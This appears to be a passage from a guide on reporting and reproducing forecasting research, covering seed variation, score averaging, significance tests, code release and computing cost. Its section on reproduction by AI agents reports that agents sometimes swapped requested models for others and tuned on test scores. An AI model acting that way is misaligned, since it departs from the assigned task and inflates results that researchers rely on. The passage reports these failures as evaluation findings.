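A *random seed* determines a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore give different errors, and sometimes one run fails completely.

Brigato and colleagues ran each model with three seeds and reported both the mean and the best error. Averaged over four horizons, TimeMixer's mean squared error on Exchange was 33,705 across all seeds and 1.40 for the best seeds. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 336-day horizon, where the three runs averaged 134,815 and the best scored 1.58. If only one run failed, its error was about 404,000. The Exchange result raised TimeMixer's average error over 14 datasets to 2,408, which put it last.

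Other models had milder failures. PatchTST's average error on BeijingAir, an air-quality dataset, was 0.864 over all seeds, the highest of the five models. Its best seeds averaged 0.576, the second lowest of the five.

The mean over seeds is too pessimistic a guide to what a user would get, because a user would probably notice an error of 404,000 on the validation data and train the model again. The minimum is too optimistic, because the best seed is known only after someone has looked at the test scores. If a model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0.400 and a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of three runs will average 0.396 and the best of ten 0.392. An author could therefore lower the reported error by about 2 per cent just by training ten times and reporting the best run.

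The median of three runs is not affected by a single failure, but it hides that failure. Authors can report both the median and the mean, list the error of every run in a file, and state how many runs failed. They can also set a rule before the test, such as retraining whenever the validation error exceeds that of the naive forecast, and apply it to every model.

Variation between random seeds matters when the gaps between models are small. On the Weather dataset, TimeXer's average error was 0.2237 and PatchTST's was 0.2245, a gap of 0.0008. TimeXer's best seeds were 0.0020 below its own mean, more than twice that gap.

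### Averaging across series and datasets

Under item 12 of the CESNET checklist, authors compare models across all the series they tested. Koumar and colleagues suggest either an ordinary mean with its standard deviation or an average that weights each series by the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of its actual values. For R², the weighted version is

$$
R^2_{w} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 R_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{MSE}_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}
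$$

The right-hand form follows because each series' R² is 1 minus the ratio of its mean squared error to its variance. The weighted score therefore measures how much of the total variation across all series the model explains.

Suppose a model forecasts traffic for two machines. On a busy server, whose traffic has a variance of 10,000, its R² is 0.99. On a quiet computer, whose traffic has a variance of 1, its R² is 0, which means it does no better than forecasting the average. The variance-weighted R² is 9,900/10,001 = 0.99, while the ordinary mean is about 0.50, so two teams could both follow item 12 and report different numbers for the same forecasts. With 999 such quiet computers, the weighted R² would still be 0.90, although the model would be useless for 99.9 per cent of the machines.

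The weighted score suits an operator planning the capacity of the whole network. It is poorly suited to anomaly detection, one of the main purposes of the CESNET data, because a security team wants good forecasts for each address. The recommended weighted RMSE is harder to justify for either purpose. It multiplies squared errors by the variance, so a large series counts once for its large errors and again for its large variance. In the example, the two RMSEs are 10 and 1, and the weighted RMSE is 10.0.

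A single extreme score can distort an ordinary mean. If 99 series have an R² of 0.9 and one nearly constant series has −50, the mean is 0.39 and the median is 0.9. Koumar and colleagues also recommend plotting the distribution of scores, which would show both the typical result and the outlier.

Averages over whole datasets have the same weakness. Demšar (2006) pointed out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that, in machine learning generally, errors on different problems may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh all the others. He recommends ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks. In the comparison of five models by Brigato and colleagues, this removes the effect of TimeMixer's failure. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer all have an average rank of 2.93, TimeMixer has 3.00 and DLinear 3.21. But ranking also makes iTransformer's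 very large lead on the brain recordings in MotorImagery count no more than a win by 0.0001. Authors should report both the ranks and the errors on each dataset.

### The Friedman test

The *Friedman test* uses average ranks to check whether several methods differ at all. With N datasets, k methods and average ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

$$
\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]
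$$

The Friedman statistic is zero when all methods have the same average rank and grows as the average ranks spread out. Brigato and colleagues applied it to six models, including iPatch (their own combination of iTransformer and PatchTST), on 14 datasets. The average ranks ran from 3.07 for iPatch to 3.71 for DLinear and iTransformer. The sum of their squares is 73.786, so the statistic is 4 × (73.786 − 73.5) = 1.14.

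If the six models were equally good, the statistic would average 5 and exceed 11.07 only 5 per cent of the time. The p-value is 0.95, so equally good models would produce ranks at least this uneven in 95 per cent of such experiments. iPatch's first place is therefore no evidence that it is the best.

Brigato and colleagues say the test demonstrates that there is no real champion. But a high p-value can't prove equality, and 14 datasets give the test little power. By Demšar's formula for comparing pairs of methods after a Friedman test, two of the six models would need average ranks at least 2.02 apart to differ significantly, and the largest gap here is 0.64.

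### The sign test and the number of comparisons

The *sign test* compares two methods by counting the datasets on which each one wins. If the methods are equally good, each should win about half. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, and Brigato and colleagues reported a significant difference with p = 0.05.

The exact probability of at least 11 heads in 14 tosses is 470/16,384 = 0.029. This is the one-sided p-value, which is appropriate if the authors decided beforehand that only a win for iPatch would count. The two-sided value, which also allows for an equally lopsided result in iTransformer's favour, is 0.057, so the 11 wins are significant at 5 per cent in the exact one-sided test but not in the exact two-sided test. Demšar's table lists 11 wins as enough for a two-sided test at 5 per cent, but it appears to use a normal approximation, which gives 0.033 here.

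Testing more pairs of models makes a "significant" result by luck more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and Brigato and colleagues tested them all. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.33 per cent and would require 13 wins. García and Herrera (2008) recommend less strict corrections for comparing all pairs and show how to publish adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 5 per cent.

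Demšar's procedure would also have stopped earlier, because it runs pairwise tests only if the Friedman test finds a difference. Brigato and colleagues could reasonably have planned a single comparison, between iPatch and iTransformer, because they built iPatch as an improved iTransformer. They would then have needed to state that plan and leave out the other 14 comparisons.

The sign test also assumes that the datasets are independent, but four of iPatch's 11 wins came from the ETT datasets, which cover only two transformers. Counting each transformer once leaves nine wins out of 12, with a two-sided p-value of 0.15. The test also does not account for the size of each win. Several of iPatch's wins were tiny, such as 0.8489 against 0.8493 on Australian rainfall, while its three losses included the largest differences overall.

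Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and sums the ranks of wins and losses separately. With 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at 5 per cent. On the published average squared errors, iPatch's losses have ranks 10, 13 and 14, which sum to 37, so the difference is not significant.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The *Diebold–Mariano test* compares two sets of forecasts for the same data. For each origin t, let $d_t$ be the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other, using whichever error measure the authors chose. With n origins and a horizon of h steps, the statistic is

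$$
DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_k\right)}}
$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is their covariance k origins apart. The covariances matter because forecasts from neighbouring origins share most of their target hours and so tend to fail together.

Suppose the town's new model has a mean absolute error 0.4 megawatts lower than the seasonal naive forecast over ten days, and the 240 hourly differences have a standard deviation of 1.6. If those differences were independent, the standard error would be 0.10 and the t-statistic 3.9. But a model that misjudges the weather tends to be wrong all day, so differences within a day are correlated. If the test instead uses the ten daily averages, and these have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is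 0.25 and the t-statistic 1.6. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

For small samples, forecasters often multiply the statistic by a correction from Harvey and others:

$$
\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}
$$

The correction factor is 0.89 for the town's 217 hourly origins and 24-hour horizon, and 0.67 for ETTh1 with 2,161 windows and a 720-hour horizon. Todd Clark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, notes in the software forum thread *DMARIANO* that the correction is valid only with the "truncated" variance estimate, which the formula above uses. For ETTh1, that estimate requires 719 covariances from 2,161 overlapping windows, so it is very unreliable and can be negative. Authors should therefore state the variance estimator and the number of lags.

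A significant result applies to one dataset, one test period and one trained copy of each model. It doesn't show that the winning model would also win on other data or with another seed. A Friedman test can compare the models across datasets, but the town's supplier cannot use it to choose a model. A significant gain may also be too small to be useful, since on a long enough test even a 0.1 per cent improvement can be significant.

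### Wording for baselines, tuning, averages and tests

For the town's supplier, with invented results, a sufficient description might be:

"We compared our network with the naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast (m = 168), exponential smoothing and DLinear, and ran all of them ourselves. For our network and DLinear, we tried all 20 combinations of five look-backs and four learning rates and chose the one with the lowest validation error for each. We trained each chosen model with five seeds, and no run failed. We report the median error and list all five errors. We averaged our network's five forecasts and compared the average with the seasonal naive forecast in a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test. The test used the quantile loss at 0.8, averaged over each day, with nine daily origins, no lagged covariances and the Harvey correction. It gave p = 0.11, and we ran no other tests."

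For a paper on many datasets, the authors might write:

"We ran every baseline ourselves. We tuned each model with 40 random-search trials per dataset and horizon, and the appendix lists every candidate value. We retrained a model with a new seed if its validation error exceeded that of the naive forecast, which happened in three of 840 runs. We report the error on each dataset, the average rank and the unweighted mean. Before testing, we planned a single comparison of our model with PatchTST, using a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 12 datasets. We averaged ETTh1 with ETTm1 and ETTh2 with ETTm2 because each pair comes from the same electricity transformer."

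## Code, software settings and computing cost

The wording suggested so far works only if authors know which of their choices matter. Their code contains all of those choices, including any they made without noticing, so readers who have it can look up what the paper leaves out.

### What the code settles

Some models have separate parameters for each series that readers can find only by reading the code, as Moretti and colleagues did with TimeMixer. Another example is DeepAR, a widely used probabilistic network. It shares its main parameters across all series, but its input includes a label for each series, which in effect gives every series a few parameters of its own.

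Even simple methods can be hard to reconstruct from a description. Boylan, Babai and colleagues (2016), in *Reproduction of Forecasting Methods in the M Competitions*, tried to reproduce the simplest methods in the first M competition, whose results appeared in 1982. For the naive forecast, taking the median of all the absolute percentage errors together gave 5.9 per cent, which matched the published figure. Taking the median for each series and then the median of those gave 5.4 per cent.

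The published equation for exponential smoothing produces forecasts that change along the horizon. Forecasts from this equation had an error of 16.6 per cent at 12 steps ahead, compared with the published 17.5 per cent. A flat forecast, which contradicts the equation, had an error of 17.5 per cent. Across ten such comparisons, the flat forecast was closer to the published figure in seven and further away in one. The competition's program probably produced flat forecasts, but this is a guess without the code.

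### What the code leaves unsettled

Code is of limited use without the data. Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026), in *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, tested Meta's open-source forecasting tool Prophet partly on Tesla's share price, which they downloaded from Yahoo Finance. They name the download library and the dates, but repeating the download may not give the same prices, because Yahoo rescales past prices whenever a company splits its shares. After a three-for-one split, every price in a new download would be a third of its earlier value, and every error in dollars would shrink by the same factor. Authors can avoid this by publishing the downloaded file where the licence allows it.

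Some libraries that used to discard the last test batch now keep it, so readers can't tell from the library's name alone which method a paper used. Authors can identify the exact version with a commit identifier, a code that the version-control system Git assigns to each saved state of a program. Shen and colleagues give 4e938a1 for TSLib and a0087ed for TFB. The versions of the underlying packages matter too, because authors leave many settings at their defaults, and defaults change.

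Optimisation software can affect results even when the method is the same. When Boylan and colleagues tried to reproduce the seasonal-adjustment study, Excel's optimiser stopped at a false minimum on one series and returned it as the solution. The team using Excel had to change the starting values.

Without the random seed, another team will train a slightly different network. Even with the seed, results may not be identical, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which can vary. Boylan and colleagues suggest claiming approximate reproducibility to a stated percentage. Authors can estimate that percentage by rerunning their code on a second machine.

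The released scripts may not be the ones that produced the paper's results. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat 22 well-known AI studies. For five, they found code for the method but not for the experiment, and for another, the settings published online differed from those used in the experiment. Such differences are easy to find when each results table has a script that runs the experiment and writes out the numbers.

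### Attempts to repeat published studies

Evanschitzky and Armstrong found in *Replications of forecasting research* that only 8.4 per cent of the empirical papers in the two leading forecasting journals between 1996 and 2008 were replications. Of these, 35.3 per cent fully supported the original finding, 45.1 per cent partly supported it, and 19.6 per cent did not support it.

The attempt by Boylan and colleagues to reproduce Miller and Williams's results shows how much unstated choices can matter. After Miller and Williams had answered its questions, one team still got different results from the other. To match the other team, it replaced rolling forecasts with non-rolling ones, chose the smoothing method by its error on the fitted data instead of the test data, and gave the optimiser different starting values. With these changes, the standard seasonal method's average error 18 months ahead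 rose from 10.9 to 13.0 per cent, an increase of 19 per cent. The largest average improvement Miller and Williams had reported for their better method was 6.7 per cent. Nobody has explained why both teams' figures still differ from the original ones.

Gundersen and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether releasing code helps, although they studied AI papers in general, from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper:

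| What the original authors shared | Papers | Fully or partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 (86 per cent) |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33 per cent) |

With so few papers, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful. But many of the data-only attempts ran out of time, which suggests that code helps partly by saving the work of rewriting it.

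In Gundersen and colleagues' study, vague or mismatched data made failure to reproduce a result more likely, but poorly documented or unversioned code did not. They counted a result as reproduced if it supported the same conclusion, so a missing seed or version number mattered less than it would to a team trying to match the exact figures.

Shen and colleagues counted 1,707 forecasting preprints since 2020, and only about one in five linked to code.

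### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents can now write code that papers don't provide. For their reproduction test, Shen and colleagues chose four papers that had appeared since June 2026, had no official code, and reported errors on ETTh1 and Traffic at the four usual horizons. An agent running on GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, made three attempts at each paper, with four hours and one graphics processor per attempt. In a second test, the agent had to run eight existing models on two new datasets three times.

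Shen and colleagues repeated both tests, giving the agent their own toolkit (TSFLab), one of two existing libraries, or an empty folder with only PyTorch, a general package for building neural networks. An attempt passed if it covered every requested result, used the right data split, fitted the scaler on training data, scored every test window and didn't tune on test scores.

| Resources | Paper reproductions passed (of 12) | Hours per pass | New-data results passed (of 48) |
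|---|---|---|---|
| TSFLab | 12 | 1.96 | 42 |
| TSLib | 10 | 2.61 | 30 |
| TFB | 7 | 2.46 | 16 |
| PyTorch only | 8 | 3.50 | 26 |

The agents did worse with TFB than with no library, mostly because they replaced the requested models with others. Agents that had only part of TSFLab used wrong ETTh1 splits, tuned on test scores and, in some cases, averaged the errors of unequal batches.

Attempts that passed the review did not always match the paper's results. With TSFLab, all 12 attempts followed the rules, but only 73 per cent of the 96 individual results came within 10 per cent of the published squared error, compared with 21 to 46 per cent for the other resources. A tolerance of 10 per cent is also generous, since a tuned iTransformer and a tuned DLinear differed by only 2 per cent on the Weather data.

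Gaps in the four papers help to explain the misses. One doesn't give the batch size or the size of its gates (a part of the network), and another omits the optimiser and its two-stage training schedule. A third lists the settings its authors searched but not the ones they chose, and the last leaves out the learning rate and the weight of its new loss term. Shen and colleagues selected these papers partly because they gave enough training detail, so many other papers probably give less. Because no official code exists, nobody can tell whether a given miss comes from the agent's guesses or from a mistake in the paper.

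The test covers only four papers whose models were quick to train, and AI agents also did the reviewing. The team that built the toolkit also designed the tasks. The 42 passes on new data are partly due to TSFLab already containing all eight models, while the two libraries lacked five of them.

Still, the low cost makes this kind of check practical. At list prices, each accepted reproduction with TSFLab used less than 25 US cents' worth of new text, excluding charges for rereading stored text and for processor time. A journal could run the check before publication and ask authors to explain any differences. Because the agent would work without the authors' help, the check would also reveal details missing from the paper.

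### Rules on releasing code

The CESNET checklist recommends public code and lists no exceptions. EPIFORGE allows authors to withhold code if they explain why. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires every author to fill in a checklist with questions about code and data, and it accepts "No" as an answer. It tells reviewers not to reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

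The CESNET rule is the strictest, but no editor enforces it. Enforcing it would exclude some useful work, such as forecasts made with a hospital's patient records. EPIFORGE's rule seems the best of the three because readers can learn from the stated reason why something is missing. A referee can also point out, for instance, that confidential data don't justify withholding the model code.

Enforcing a reporting rule matters as much as how it is worded. The *International Journal of Forecasting* requires descriptions of data and methods sufficient for replication, but Boylan and colleagues observe that its reviewers and editors seldom ask for the details. They mention a mathematics journal that instead rewards papers with accompanying code by printing a small R in a diamond on them.

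They also recommend providing a flowchart of the method with the code. Rerunning the original program can repeat its errors, while someone who writes a new program from the flowchart may discover them. Few people can still read programs in APL, a language from the 1960s, but a flowchart from that time is still easy to follow.

### Private data and commercial models

When authors can't release everything, stored forecasts are the most useful substitute. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the organisers provided the means to reproduce the competition's submissions. According to *M4 methods*, a copy of the competition's code repository, not all participants shared their code. The copy does contain the forecasts of all 49 valid submissions, so anyone can rescore even the undisclosed methods, as with the M3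 forecasts. Stored forecasts can't show how a team trained its model or whether information leaked from the test period.

Forecasts for small datasets take little space to store. For ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 hours, one model produces 2,161 windows of 720 values for seven variables, or 10.9 million numbers, which fit into 44 megabytes. The same test on the 321 customers of the Electricity dataset produces about a billion numbers, which take up 4 gigabytes. For datasets this large, authors could store one forecast a day and the error of every window.

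If the data are confidential, authors can divide the actual values and the forecasts by the same secret constant before publishing them. This hides the level of demand and leaves every relative comparison of mean absolute errors unchanged. It still reveals the daily pattern, which a factory may not want to disclose. A synthetic sample, meaning invented data in the same format, reveals less. Readers can use it to run the program and to test for leakage by altering values after the forecast origin, but not to check the reported accuracy.

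The seller of a commercial model can change or withdraw it, so authors who use one through an online service should give the exact version and dates of use, and store every input and output. Gundersen and colleagues treated code shared only as a compiled program as missing, because nobody could inspect it. Readers can't inspect a paid forecasting service either, or keep a copy of it. Authors can run a second test with an open model so that readers have at least one result they can repeat.

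### Computing cost

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018) reported that machine-learning methods were less accurate than statistical ones and needed considerably more computing. Neural networks have improved since then, but readers still need to know how much computing a gain in accuracy requires. In *M4 Competition*, his announcement of the contest in Foresight, Spyros Makridakis promised a measure of each method's computing needs for this purpose.

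Suppose forecast errors cost the town's electricity supplier 300 euros a day, and a new model cuts that by 1 per cent, or 3 euros. If refitting the model every night takes two hours on a graphics processor rented at 2 euros an hour, computing costs 4 euros and the supplier loses a euro a day. A supplier a hundred times larger would save 300 euros a day, and its computing bill would be about the same if it also forecasts a single total.

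Running time can also rule a model out. A network operator that wants an hourly forecast for each of the 275,124 addresses in the CESNET data has 13 milliseconds per address if it handles them one at a time. A model that needs 50 milliseconds per address would take almost four hours to forecast them all. Processing many addresses together is much faster, so a paper that reports inference time (the time a trained model takes to forecast) should also state the batch size. Peak memory determines whether the model fits on the user's machine.

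Running times depend on the hardware, so times from different papers can't be compared. Authors need to time the baselines on the same machine as their own model. Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023), in *TSPP*, went further and gave every model the same number of computing hours for tuning on the same system, so their comparison takes computing time into account.

One training run can take a small fraction of a study's total computing time. Suppose a paper compares eight models on seven datasets at four horizons, with 40 tuning trials and three final runs for each combination. That makes 9,632 runs, which would take 67 days on one graphics processor at ten minutes each. A team planning to repeat the study needs this total, not only the time per run. In its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks for the computing resources used by each experiment and in total, and whether the project needed more computing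 than the paper reports, for example for failed experiments.

### Wording for code and computing cost

For the town's supplier, with invented figures, a sufficient description might be:

"Our code is public (commit 7c41e09), with a file of exact package versions and one script for each results table. The scripts set all random seeds. We reran them on a second machine, and no error changed by more than 0.5 per cent. The supplier does not allow us to publish its demand data, so we publish a synthetic sample of 1,200 hours in the same format. We also publish all 216 test forecasts from each model and the actual values, all divided by an undisclosed constant."

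"We ran everything on one NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada graphics processor. Training our network took six minutes and 3 gigabytes of memory, and DLinear took 40 seconds and 1 gigabyte. Either model makes a day's forecast in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The whole study took 31 hours of processor time, including tuning and nine hours of experiments that we do not report."

For a commercial model, authors could add:

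"We obtained the forecasts of model C, version 3.2, through its online service on 5 and 6 October 2026. Its makers do not publish the code or the weights. We publish all inputs and forecasts. The whole test cost 14 euros in fees."
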